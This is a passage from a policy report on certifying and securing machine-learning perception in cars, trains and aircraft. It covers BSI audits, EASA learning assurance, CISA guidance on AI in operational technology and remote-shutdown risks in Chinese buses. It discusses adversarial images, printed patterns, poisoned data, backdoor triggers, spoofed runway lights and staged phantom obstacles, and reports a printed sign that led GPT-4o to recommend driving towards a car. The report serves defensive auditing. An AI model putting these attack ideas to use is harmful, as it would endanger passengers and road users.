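Alagarswamy and colleagues give their 90% only as an example, without defending it. They write that in a real audit, domain experts would have to justify the figure, considering the operational design domain, the other safeguards and the level of automation. This is right, because a sign assistant that only informs the driver doesn't need to be as reliable as one that sets the car's speed. But it leaves open who chooses the experts. If the manufacturer does, its own engineers may decide how strict its audit is.

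Engineers can derive the threshold for rain from how often it rains heavily and what happens after a missed sign. They can't derive a threshold for attacks this way, as we saw with the failure rates in the safe.trAIn example. Instead, someone has to decide how much effort an attacker should need. It would be sensible for the approval authority to set a minimum, such as a month's work with full access to the model, and leave only the details for manufacturers to argue about.

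In March 2025, Britain and Germany proposed a UN working group on AI in vehicles. Their paper stated that approval authorities and technical services "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI functions, according to UNECE's *AI* (2025). BSI had submitted its guideline about six weeks earlier.

### From edited photographs to the road

A computer can add rain to thousands of photographs in minutes and repeat exactly the same test later. But drawing streaks over a picture may not reproduce spray from a lorry, drops on the lens or glare on a wet sign. Alagarswamy and colleagues acknowledge that experts would have to check whether the simulated rain is representative.

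The attack in the trial audit was even less realistic, because it altered the image file directly. An attacker would first have to break into the car's computer, and could then probably cause more damage in simpler ways. The team says that physical attacks are the greater threat and that testing against them matters more. It also wants to move some tests from simulation to real hardware and test sites, and to audit more than the classifier.

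A failed test on edited photographs doesn't mean the car will fail on the road. The PGD attack defeated the network on almost four in five images, but most of the stickers Wang and colleagues tested on real cars had no effect.

Testing only the classifier can also understate the risk. If a car stores the signs it recognizes, a brief misclassification is enough for it to accept a fake one. A classifier that resists a fake sign in 70% of images could therefore pass a lenient test even though the car would accept the sign on most approaches. Classifier tests are useful for finding weaknesses with little effort during development. For approval, the auditor should also test the complete car with printed signs, at least for the attacks that worked best on the classifier.

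### After an update

An audit applies to one version of the model. If the manufacturer retrains the network to recognise a new type of sign, its parameters change, and nobody can tell from the old results how the new version will react to an attack. Two versions could both be 91% accurate but misread different signs.

In June 2024, WP.29, the UN's vehicle forum, adopted considerations on AI in road vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they recommend that an update to an AI function not significantly change certified functions unless certification is resumed. It is unclear what counts as a significant change. For security, it isn't enough for a manufacturer to show that a retrained sign classifier has the same purpose and average accuracy as before, because an attacker looks for individual images on which the new version fails.

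GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026), a set of slides from the testing company DEKRA, warns that AI that keeps changing may be difficult to certify fully under the traditional schemes for security products. It suggests that evaluators could instead assess a defined component in a defined configuration, including its model, interfaces and mechanism for secure updates and retraining. Like signed updates on trains, a secure update mechanism keeps out tampered models but doesn't show that the manufacturer's next genuine model will resist a sticker attack.

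The project's toolbox helps with repeat tests. Its modular design lets the team add functions and requirements over time, and software can rerun a measurement on every new version. People have to review the documents and inspect 60 heat maps for each type of sign. A workable rule might be to rerun all measurements after each retraining and repeat the reviews only when the data or the development process has changed.

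Repeated tests also give the manufacturer more chances to pass a weak model by luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy in the rain is 89.5%, just below the 90% threshold. On a random sample of 2,580 images, it would pass about one time in five. If the manufacturer submitted five equally weak versions, each tested on a new sample, the chance that at least one passed would be about two in three. The auditor could guard against this by requiring a safety margin, such as a minimum score of 91.2%.

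If the auditor reuses the same images, developers could gradually fit the model to the test, even without meaning to. A fixed attack has the same weakness. Training a network on images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD) makes it more resistant to PGD but helps much less against a printed patch. The auditor therefore needs secret test images and a changing selection of attacks, which makes it harder to compare results from year to year.

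### The supplier helped write the test

Of the eight people who wrote the 2023 paper, three worked for ZF, three for TÜVIT and two for BSI. The paper names two main contributors, one from ZF and one from TÜVIT. ZF sells systems for driver assistance and automated driving, so it has an interest in which tests become mandatory. TÜVIT is paid to test products and would gain customers if such audits became mandatory.

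BSI answers that it has no good alternative. Bargstädt-Franke, who headed the agency's department for cybersecurity in digitalisation, told Hammerschmidt that "testing standards cannot be developed on paper" and that BSI needed partners from practice to find out what goes wrong in operation. In B2B Cyber Security's account of the follow-up project, von Twickel also calls a close exchange with research, industry and authorities essential. The argument is partly convincing, since a test that nobody can carry out on a real car would be useless, and ZF knows better than any agency where such systems are weak.

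A biased test would probably leave something out, such as an attack that the supplier's own camera handles badly, or set a threshold that the supplier's current product happens to meet, rather than contain false statements. The trial audit shows no sign of this, and the team published two failures. But the model that failed was a small network trained on public data, so neither ZF nor any of its customers had anything to lose.

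ZF and TÜVIT helped to write the procedure, but their influence is manageable because the procedure leaves the attacks and thresholds open. If the authority sets these itself and has other laboratories try the procedure on competitors' products, it matters much less who wrote the first version. Leaving them to industry would give the supplier the most influence where the procedure is vaguest.

### What became of the guideline

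BSI submitted the guideline to GRVA, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles, for its session of 20 to 24 January 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* (2025) lists it among the informal documents. GRVA had put AI on its agenda to exchange views, so BSI was contributing to that discussion rather than proposing a rule.

In March 2025 WP.29 set up the working group that Britain and Germany had proposed, to review existing standards and research and write guidance on good practice. Germany submitted a literature review and a guidance document to the group in December. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Discussion Topic* lists the UN papers on the subject for 2025 and includes no revised version of the BSI guideline.

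The group has so far concentrated on definitions, examples of use and risks. It has listed 23 risks, including poisoned data and insufficient test coverage, and matched them with standards that might help, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A summary of its reference list from April 2026 includes ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/SAE 21434 but not the BSI guideline, although the full list may include it. In July 2026 the group was still discussing how to reorganise its draft.

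Governments also disagree about how quickly to regulate AI. In January 2026 the Canadian representative encouraged experts to work with industry and not to treat regulation as mature enough, according to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA*. Two months later the Swedish representative pointed out that someone would eventually have to clarify how approval authorities and technical services should assess AI.

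The UN papers therefore contain no evidence that the guideline has become mandatory anywhere. A technical service could still use it voluntarily, since UN Regulation No. 155 requires security tests without prescribing a method for learned components. There is no public record of whether any has done so.

BSI has moved on to a more general scheme, a draft framework called A5. According to the security company usd, A5 contains criteria and an audit method for the trustworthiness of AI systems, based on the international auditing standard ISAE 3000. Its first module is a baseline that does not depend on the technology or application. For a car or a train, an auditor would still have to decide what to assume an attacker can do and how often the function may fail, which AIMobilityAudit was working on.

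## The European aviation regulator's scheme for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs and is also writing the method that applicants will have to use to show that a machine-learning component is safe. On the German railways, funded projects such as safe.trAIn proposed the methods, and the authority that approves trains doesn't have to accept them. An aircraft maker that follows EASA's method at least knows that its evidence is the kind the agency asked for.

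Industry still has a say in the agency's requirements. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists Boeing, Thales, Amazon and the US aviation authority among the members of the group that helped draft the first proposed rules. Boeing and Thales sell aircraft or avionics, so they have an interest in how strict the tests are, as ZF does in the BSI project.

### From concept papers to rules

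EASA began with concept papers, which describe what it expects its future rules to require. The first, in December 2021, dealt with machine learning that assists people. Issue 02, in March 2024, added systems that work with people as a team. EASA states that Issue 02 is not definitive guidance, but it can apply parts of the paper to an individual project through a special condition, a requirement written for a design that the existing rules don't fit. According to its AI roadmap, EASA already does this. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that one such project, a system for detecting other aircraft, might be certified early in 2026.

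EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is supposed to apply the general specifications to individual areas such as aircraft design and air traffic control. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reported that it was planned for 2026. Until the rules are final, each applicant has to negotiate its evidence with EASA.

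Engineers also need a standard for producing the evidence. SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, are writing one together, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. A first ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) schedules a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for that June. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists ED-324 as still under development.

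### What a learned component may do

EASA classifies AI by how much authority people give it. Level 0 covers background analysis that isn't linked to a decision. The table shows the other levels, with the sublevels described in mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the latest concept paper. The landing examples are illustrative.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example during a landing | Guidance so far |
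| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A | Sharpens what a person perceives | Outlines the runway on the pilot's display | Formal proposal |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | Suggests abandoning the landing | Formal proposal |
| 2A | Acts towards the person's goal, under supervision | Steers the approach while the pilot watches | Formal proposal |
| 2B | Shares a goal with the person | Divides the landing tasks with the pilot as conditions change | Formal proposal |
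| 3A | Has full authority, with a person ready to step in when alerted | Lands the aircraft under remote oversight | Draft concept paper |
| 3B | Has full authority, with nobody involved | Lands the aircraft unsupervised | Draft concept paper |

The draft concept paper in the last two rows is Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) published in June and opened for comment until 12 August.

A second scale measures how much harm a failure could cause. Each component gets a development assurance level (DAL), from A for the most critical functions to E for those with no effect on safety. The higher the level, the more rigorously the developer has to work. The first issue of ED-324 goes no higher than level C.

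| Worst effect of a failure | Usual DAL | Target for large aeroplanes, per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed to show this with 95% confidence | Within the first issue of ED-324 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Yes |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Yes |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | No |
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | No |

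For conventional software, regulators normally rely on the rigour of development rather than asking for a failure probability. SAE International and EUROCAE, however, treat safety in machine learning as a matter of performance against thresholds and accepted errors. They may stop where they do because a developer could perhaps collect 300,000 hours of recordings with a fleet of aircraft, but not 30 million (fourth column).

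For a runway detector, the limit matters more than the level of authority. If the detector alone guides an automatic landing in fog, an error could destroy the aircraft, so the function is level A and outside the standard. If it outlines the runway for a pilot who can also see it, an error might be classed only as major. The standard therefore covers the detector mainly where the crew could manage without it.

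Established practice may offer a way around this, because it allows a level C component to contribute to a level A function if an independent level A component can prevent the catastrophe by itself. A conventional instrument landing system could do this for the runway detector. But as with redundant detectors on a train, the argument only holds if an attacker can't make both fail together.

### A runway detector, step by step

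Engineers usually draw the development of aircraft systems as a V, with requirements going down the left side and tests coming up the right. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean adapted this into a W for machine learning. In their report *CoDANN II* (2021), the first half of the W covers data, training and checks of the trained model, and the second half covers building the model into the aircraft and checking it again. EASA calls the whole process learning assurance.

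Issue 02 includes a use case on visual landing guidance, developed with Daedalean. The figures in the example below are invented unless a source is given.

**Operational domain.** The applicant describes the operating conditions for the whole system, such as daytime approaches to paved runways in at least 5 km visibility. It then writes a more detailed operational design domain for the learned component, with ranges for distance, approach angle, sun position and dirt on the lens. Engineers can't trace a trained network back to requirements line by line, as they can with conventional code, so EASA accepts the declared conditions as a "proxy" for traceability, according to mefby. The applicant checks everything that follows against the resulting list of parameters and limits.

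**Data.** *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the design domain also determines which images the applicant needs. If the applicant distinguishes four kinds of light, five of weather, six distance bands, three sideways positions and four runway surfaces, there are 1,440 combinations, which require 72,000 images at 50 each. Collecting them is expensive: Airbus used about 450 flights to gather video for ATTOL, its project on automatic taxiing, take-off and landing.

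The evidence consists of a coverage table without important gaps, label checks, and records of where the images came from. MLEAP, an EASA research project, produced a grid for choosing methods to check that data are complete and representative. Software that labels the images may also need to be qualified. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific authorities that a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but should be qualified if a safety-related activity relies on the output unchecked.

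At the training stage, the applicant records the network's architecture, the training settings and the reasons for choosing them, so that another engineer could repeat the work. The applicant must also show that the network is neither too simple for the task nor fitted so closely to the training images that it fails on others. Most of what the applicant submits is records and learning curves, which are weak evidence of safety but make later errors easier to trace.

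**Model verification.** The applicant now tests the network on images that it kept separate. It needs to know how far the true error rate could exceed the measured one. A simple bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is:

True error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

Here n is the number of independent test cases. Suppose the network misplaces the runway in 0.2% of 10,000 test images. For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the second term is 1.2 percentage points, so the true rate is at most 1.4%.

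But images from one approach resemble each other. If the camera takes ten images a second for 40 seconds on each approach, the 10,000 images come from only 25 approaches. Counting approaches instead of images raises the second term to about 24 percentage points. The applicant therefore needs images from many airports and many days of weather.

Flight tests alone can't supply that many cases. Besides its video flights, Airbus made six ATTOL flights to test automatic flight, each with five take-offs and landings. Even if all 30 landings were perfect, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in ten landings would fail. That was enough for the demonstration Airbus wanted, but certification would need far more evidence.

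The bound also assumes that future approaches resemble the test approaches, so, like the miss rates measured for trains, it doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

**Implementation.** The network must now run on the aircraft's computer, often in a compressed form. The applicant repeats the tests on that hardware so that the evidence covers the version that will fly, compares the outputs with the original network's, and measures the longest time the computer takes to process an image. The applicant should also repeat any attack tests, because compression affected how well attacks transferred in KI-LOK.

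**Monitoring.** After approval, somebody has to monitor the detector in case it gets worse. EASA suggests that authorities ask how the operator will detect and manage data drift, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour. An airline could record every approach where the detector and satellite navigation disagreed about the runway's position. If the airline kept the images, these records would show problems that the tests missed.

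The detector may not learn from these images in flight. The first issue of ED-324 covers only supervised learning that is finished before the component enters service. The developer may use the recordings to train a new version on the ground, but then has to produce new evidence for it. The ban also helps security, since nobody can gradually retrain the detector in flight by showing it misleading scenes, although somebody could still try to get such scenes into the recordings for the next version.

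Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A developer can run the trials in a simulator and then freeze what the system has learned, so it doesn't have to learn in service.

### What the scheme asks about attacks

According to mefby, the draft concept paper requires every applicant to carry out a full security assessment, however low the criticality. Issue 02 had already asked applicants to identify security risks specific to machine learning that could affect safety, document how they would reduce them, and verify that the protection works. These risks include poisoned data and deceptive images. The objective does not specify how hard a tester must try to fool the model, so two applicants could meet it with very different amounts of effort.

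The assessment fits into a process that aircraft makers already know. EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes require protection against "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could endanger the aircraft. Security engineers take the dangerous failures from the safety analysis, for example "the guidance points beside the runway at a height of 60 m". They work out how an attacker could cause each failure and rate how difficult that would be. The more severe the failure, the more difficult the attack has to be. If an attack is too easy, the engineers add protections and test them.

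As on trains, this works well against somebody who swaps the model file and less well against poisoned training data, because the poisoning happens at the developer or its data supplier, perhaps years before the aircraft exists. Separate EU rules, known as Part-IS, require aviation organisations to manage their information security. EASA says its AI rulemaking may affect one of these regulations.

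The process is less suited to deceptive scenes. EASA's guidance on unauthorised electronic interactions includes forged data but excludes physical attacks and jamming, and an assessor could classify a deceptive pattern beside the runway as either forged data or a physical attack. The concept paper's question about risks specific to machine learning should cover the pattern either way, but the paper isn't binding.

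The attack is difficult anyway because an aircraft approaches at an angle of about 3°, which makes a pattern lying on the ground appear squashed to about a nineteenth of its length. In an image from a camera with 4,096 pixels across a 60° field of view, a 45 m wide runway 3 km away is about 59 pixels wide, but a 10 m square tarpaulin lying flat at that distance is 13 pixels wide and less than one pixel high. An attacker would need a very long pattern or an upright one, and airport staff would probably notice either.

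False runway lights at night are a more plausible attack, and they could deceive a pilot too. The aircraft can check the detected runway against a stored map and its satellite position, so the attacker would also have to spoof the satellite signal or place the lights close to the real runway. A good security test would combine false lights with a spoofed satellite signal.

ED-324 doesn't yet help with any of this, because its first issue leaves out information security. The committee approved a subgroup on the subject in July 2025. A month later, the subgroup was still writing its charter and planned to start by analysing the gaps. An applicant could probably follow the first issue completely without trying to attack its own model. The applicant would have to rely on EASA's concept paper to connect ED-324 to security standards that weren't written for learned models.

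### Where applicants get stuck

Applicants have to define the operational domain first, and EASA specifies what properties the definition must have but not how to write it. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) criticises the lack of guidance on a format or method. One applicant might divide visibility into three bands and another into thirty, and their coverage tables would look equally complete. A regulator that writes its own method could fix this fairly easily by publishing a worked example with all the parameters filled in.

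Some applicants avoid the problem by using less machine learning. EASA notes in Issue 02 that aviation's high safety standards are leading some applicants towards knowledge-based AI, which draws conclusions from facts and rules written by people. This may suit a system that advises on a diversion, but it is less promising for finding a runway in a camera image, because nobody has written good enough rules for that task.

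The limit at level C is probably the largest obstacle for anyone who wants to land an aircraft by camera alone. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 would let EASA lower the required assurance level by one step if an applicant can show that its AI makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. That seems sensible for a detector that warns pilots about an occupied runway, since a warning system that helps often is better than none. But the applicant would calculate the benefit from ordinary flights, and an attacker could make the detector give false warnings or none at all. EASA should ask the applicant to recalculate the benefit with some successful attacks included before it lowers the level.

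## Joint guidance from security agencies on AI in industrial control

Much of the influence of national cybersecurity agencies comes from advice, because they don't approve vehicles as EASA approves aircraft. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published advice for operators of critical infrastructure who use AI in operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, wrote the document, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), with its Australian counterpart. The other signatories are the FBI, the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany (the BSI, which had commissioned AIMobilityAudit), the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK (the NCSC).

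The document covers vehicles only briefly. The agencies mention autonomous driving as a use of machine learning, and automated vehicle traffic as an example of OT that can hurt people, but both of their worked examples are about predicting when equipment needs maintenance. The named contributors are the oil company BP and five technology firms. Unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations also contributed, and they may have included a railway.

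### Four principles, all voluntary

The agencies advise operators to:

1. understand AI, including its risks and how to develop it securely, and train their staff
2. consider whether AI suits the task at all, and examine the data, the suppliers and the effect on existing equipment
3. decide who is responsible for the AI, and test it thoroughly
4. build in oversight and a way to carry on safely when the AI fails

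In a disclaimer, the agencies state that the document imposes no requirements and that following it is voluntary. This applies to German railways too, even though the BSI signed the document.

A railway's legal duties come from laws such as NIS2, which requires operators to take the state of the art into account when they protect their systems. An authority could therefore cite the joint guidance as evidence of what a careful operator does. This evidence would be weak on many points, because the agencies often recommend an aim, such as thorough testing, without setting a level for operators to reach.

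### Who makes the safety decision

The agencies' firmest advice is that AI such as large language models, the kind behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

It isn't clear what "such as" covers. If it covers all AI, a railway that followed the advice could not let a learned detector decide whether to brake, and driverless trains on fast open lines would probably have to wait. The narrower reading seems more plausible, because the agencies' main reason is that these models can produce convincing but false answers. The agencies also advise operators to "limit" AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, which is not a ban. But they warn that AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently.

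On either reading, a railway should not use a vision-language model to judge whether a strange scene on the line is dangerous. The experiment in which a printed sign led GPT-4o to recommend continuing to drive towards a car supports this advice.

CISA and its partners also write that "humans are responsible for functional safety". They don't specify which humans, but they advise the operator to agree on roles with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator. On a driverless train, responsibility for spotting obstacles shifts from one driver to the people who chose the training data, set the thresholds, approved the train and run the control centre. The contract should at least name the person who must act when somebody reports a successful attack.

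### Buying an obstacle detector

If a regional railway wanted to buy a learned obstacle detector, the agencies would advise it to check first whether an established technology could do the job. Such a technology may be enough for slow trips out of the depot, since AutomatedTrain detects obstacles without AI. For a fast line, the railway would probably also have to question the supplier. The table lists questions about the detector based on the agencies' advice on suppliers.

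| What the agencies advise operators to demand | Question for the detector's supplier | Does EU law require it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Details of all AI features | Which functions use learned models, and can any of them delay braking? | Not specifically |
| A list of software components and the origin of the models | Who supplied the pre-trained models, and where are they hosted? | Partly: the Cyber Resilience Act will require a component list, but the maker need not give it to buyers |
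| Notice of signs that the AI may give bad advice or act wrongly | Will you tell us if the detector misses a person at another railway? | Partly, for exploited vulnerabilities |
| A policy on the operator's data | May you train on our camera recordings? | Partly, where people are identifiable |
| Operation without a constant internet connection | Does the detector keep working in a tunnel? | Not specifically |
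| Control over switching AI features off | How fast may the train run without the detector? | Not specifically |

The notice in the third row could be the most useful for security because it applies whether or not a deceptive pattern counts as a vulnerability. A supplier would have to report that its detector misses people in a certain coat even if nobody had exploited this. The railway should mention missed obstacles explicitly in the contract, because a supplier could otherwise argue that a detector that did nothing took no wrong action.

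The agencies recommend testing first in simple set-ups, then in realistic ones with real control hardware, and finally in live operation. The railway could begin with recordings and simulations, then connect the detector to a real brake controller on a bench. After that, it could run the train towards dummies on a closed track, with and without printed patterns, and finally run it on the line with a driver on board.

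The agencies also recommend adding adversarial inputs and poisoned data to the list of threats, and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. They refer operators to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI, which would help the railway's security team choose which attacks to try. The railway would still have to decide how many patterns the testers print, how much they know about the model, and how many failures it will accept.

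Another piece of advice is to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. For illustration, suppose a train covers 150,000 km a year and stops unnecessarily once every 10,000 km. It would make 15 false stops a year, while safe.trAIn expected less than one encounter with a dangerous obstacle, so at least 15 of every 16 stops would be false. A remote operator who has to clear the train to continue would soon expect a false alarm every time. An attacker could reinforce that expectation by staging a few phantoms before putting a real obstacle on the track.

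### When to go back to a driver

CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI, for instance when the AI's performance drops too low. A performance threshold works for a model that predicts generator failures, because the operator eventually finds out whether each prediction was right. A railway doesn't normally find out that its detector has missed a person until there is an accident or a near miss.

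A fleet of 50 trains would meet at most 50 dangerous obstacles a year. If the miss rate rose from 1% to 10%, the first miss would come after an average of ten encounters, or at least ten weeks, and could kill someone.

The railway could instead put a dummy beside the line, well clear of the rails, and count how often passing trains detect it. Suppose trains pass it 100 times a day and a working detector misses it 1% of the time. If the railway reverts to manual driving after five misses in a day, it will revert unnecessarily about once in ten months. If the miss rate rises to 10%, the rule has a 98% chance of catching the increase on the first day. These figures assume that misses are independent, so a foggy morning could trigger the rule more often.

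A dummy would expose a dirty lens or a bad update, but not a backdoor whose trigger it doesn't carry, or a pattern that somebody puts up for an hour at another place. The railway would need further reasons to revert:

- the camera and the lidar repeatedly disagree at the same place
- the model file on the train isn't the approved version
- somebody publishes an attack that works on this detector, and the railway hasn't yet found a defence

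### Where a train differs from a plant

In a power station, reverting to manual control means people in the control room take over. A GoA4 train may have no staff on board, so it has to stop and wait for a remote driver or for staff to reach it. If it waits long enough, passengers may climb out onto the track. The remote driver also depends on a camera and a radio link, which an attacker may have interfered with too.

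The agencies want AI to fail without disrupting critical operations, but when a train can no longer detect obstacles ahead, the safe response is usually to brake, which disrupts operations. As a compromise, the train could continue slowly using a simpler detector, such as lidar with a hand-written rule.

Withdrawing the detector from a whole fleet is harder, because the railway would suddenly need a driver for every train. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI lose their manual skills. A railway that no longer employs enough drivers would have to cancel trains, so an attacker might force a shutdown just by publishing a convincing attack.

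Human approval also takes too long when a train is moving fast. A remote operator might need five seconds to look at an image and decide, and in that time a train at 80 km/h travels 111 m. The Dutch train needs another 247 m to stop, for a total of 358 m. The train therefore has to brake by itself, and the operator can decide only when it may continue. This arrangement does not protect a person the detector has missed, because the operator receives no alarm.

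Some of the other advice has to be adapted for trains. The agencies suggest checking AI outputs against other sensors, including human senses, but on an unstaffed train a lidar would have to provide that check. They also prefer designs that send data out of the control network, so that the AI has no permanent access to it. A railway can do this with recordings for later analysis, but the detector has to send messages to the brakes.

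The agencies also recommend continuously refining models with new data. An operator could do this fairly freely with a model that forecasts maintenance, but not with an obstacle detector, which needs new safety evidence after each change.

### Zero trust on board

Later US guidance covers zero trust, a way of designing networks that assumes attackers are already inside and checks every user, device and connection. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and three US government departments, counts transport systems as OT. It doesn't discuss AI, but parts of it apply to driverless trains.

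The agencies advise separating control systems from safety systems. On a train, this means an intruder who reaches the computer that drives it should not also be able to switch off the automatic speed protection. The agencies also advise that security checks must never block emergency access. The stop command that attackers misused in Poland gave everyone such access, without any of the safeguards that CISA recommends, such as short-lived emergency accounts and close auditing.

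The guide also recommends deciding in advance when to shut down. If an operator detects an intruder in a safety network, stopping operations can keep the damage purely financial. A railway could plan to stop driverless running as soon as it finds an intruder in the server that distributes its detector models. Like the measures in IEC 62443, though, zero trust does not stop a deceptive pattern.

The NSA published its own zero-trust guidance on 8 October 2026, mainly for military and defence-industry networks. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* lists five sectors that the NSA considers at risk, including energy and water but not transport. According to ExecutiveGov, the NSA warns that AI in OT gives attackers new ways in, and that attackers use AI themselves to scout targets and develop exploits faster. For a railway, this mainly raises the risk of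 a break-in at the detector's supplier.

In July 2025 the US Department of War directed its components to reach at least a set target level of zero trust in all their systems, including operational technology (OT). The joint guidance on AI does not give anyone the power to require the same of a civilian railway.

### How advice could become a requirement

The agencies always use "safety" to mean functional safety and "security" to mean protecting information and information systems. This helps a German railway and an American supplier, for example, avoid confusing the two in a contract. As with R155, it is unclear whether this definition of security covers a printed pattern. The agencies mention adversarial inputs but don't explain how to deal with a staged scene.

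Intelligence and police agencies also know about attacks that a railway would never hear of. The joint guidance contains little of that knowledge. It describes types of attack but no actual attack on a machine-learning component.

The lack of test criteria is a bigger weakness, and the agencies give part of the reason. They write that current AI standards are mostly meant for office IT, that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for OT, and that nobody yet knows whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for OT. They recommend three documents on general AI security from the European standards body ETSI.

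Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Agencies Release New Guidance to Secure Industrial Networks* reports on another set of principles, led by the NCSC, for connecting operational technology (OT) securely. The principles would help a railway protect the link to its remote drivers, but they too are advisory.

Buyers can make such advice binding by putting it into contracts. GovWin IQ's *CISA’s Tips on Securely Integrating AI in OT Points the Way* (2025), a market analysis for companies that sell to the US government, advises suppliers to prepare for specific contract requirements. A railway could demand answers to the questions in the table and add its own pass mark for attack tests. A large operator could probably insist on this, but a small one buying ten trains might have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

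WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) alerted water utilities to the guidance one day after publication, but this does not show that utilities used it. For railways, the best evidence of use would be a tender in which the buyer asks where a detector's models came from and sets a threshold for returning control to a human driver.

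## Chinese-made buses and the US rule on connected vehicles

The agencies' joint guidance advises operators to ask where a supplier's models come from. Some authorities go further and treat the supplier's country as a security risk in itself. In Norway, a bus operator tested a Chinese bus and then restricted the manufacturer's access to it. The United States is closing its market to car technology with links to China or Russia, whether or not anyone has found a fault in it.

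### Two buses in a mountain

In the summer of 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, took two electric buses to a disused mine in Sandvika. MojaNorwegia's *China Could Shut Down Buses in Oslo. Test Reveals Major Security Risks* reports that Ruter moved the buses in secret and that specialists took them apart where no outside signal could reach them. One was a new bus from Yutong, a Chinese company that is the world's largest bus maker, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL.

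Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air, through a Romanian SIM card, while the Dutch bus could not. This connection also gave Yutong access to the control system for the bus's battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable.

The test found no risk of Yutong watching passengers, because the bus's cameras were not connected to the internet. Ruter reported no attempt by Yutong to interfere with a bus. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses* (2025) corrects a German report that the investigation had shown 850 buses in Norway could be controlled and stopped from China. Ruter had examined one Yutong bus and found a connection that any manufacturer needs for over-the-air updates.

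The test is also weak evidence that Chinese buses are riskier than Dutch ones, because it compared a new Chinese bus with an older VDL, and a new VDL might accept remote updates too.

The Yutong bus was easy to protect because its systems are loosely connected to each other and share a single link to the outside. Ruter is developing firewalls for that link and can delay incoming signals so its staff see an update before it reaches the bus. It also plans stricter security requirements for future purchases.

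Neither bus was driverless, and Ruter doesn't describe any tests of learned software. It compares the functions of today's buses with those of a car from 2016, and its experts expect the risk to grow as buses gain driver assistance and automation. Delaying an update would help less on a driverless bus, because staff might notice a new command to the battery but couldn't tell from a new model file what the model had learned.

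### Denials, inquiries and no British ban

According to EVMagz, Yutong said that nobody can manipulate steering, braking or acceleration through the software connections. This only partly answers Ruter's finding of access to the battery and power supply, because cutting the power would stop a bus even if nobody could reach its brakes remotely. Yutong also said that it encrypts vehicle data and that nobody can access them without the customer's permission, but that concerns privacy rather than shutdown.

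Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, opened its own inquiry. Its chief operating officer said that any electric bus or car with online access to its software, not just Chinese ones, could in principle be deactivated remotely, as Thubron reports in *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down*. Investigators later found the same equipment in Danish Yutong buses, and removing the SIM card can disrupt other systems, according to Money.bg's *Yutong, които продават автобуси и в България, могат да блокират дистанционно возилата*.

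Britain's transport ministry and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) examined the buses, about 700 of which are in service there. The NCSC confirmed that a remote shutdown was "technically possible" but said there was no concrete evidence of one, according to DonanımHaber's *İngiltere’de Çinli elektrikli otobüs krizi*. The government did not plan to stop the sale or use of the buses.

UK ministers may soon have broader powers to restrict risky technology providers under late amendments to a cybersecurity bill (Townsend, 2026, *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*).

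### What the US rule covers

The US Commerce Department published its rule on connected vehicles in January 2025, and it took effect that March. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) gives two main reasons for it. The first is that carmakers and suppliers could send sensitive data abroad, or somebody could use their access to manipulate cars remotely. The second is that China and Russia can legally compel companies under their jurisdiction to cooperate with their security services.

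The department first considered six vehicle systems and then narrowed the rule to two, external communications and automated driving. The table shows how the rule treats products from suppliers that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over.

| Product | Covered? | Start of the ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware for communication above 450 MHz, such as cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth modules | Yes | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |
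| Software for those communications | Yes | Model year 2027 |
| Software for automated driving | Yes | Model year 2027 |
| Hardware used only for sensing, such as lidar, radar and cameras | No | |
| Receivers for satellite positioning | No | |
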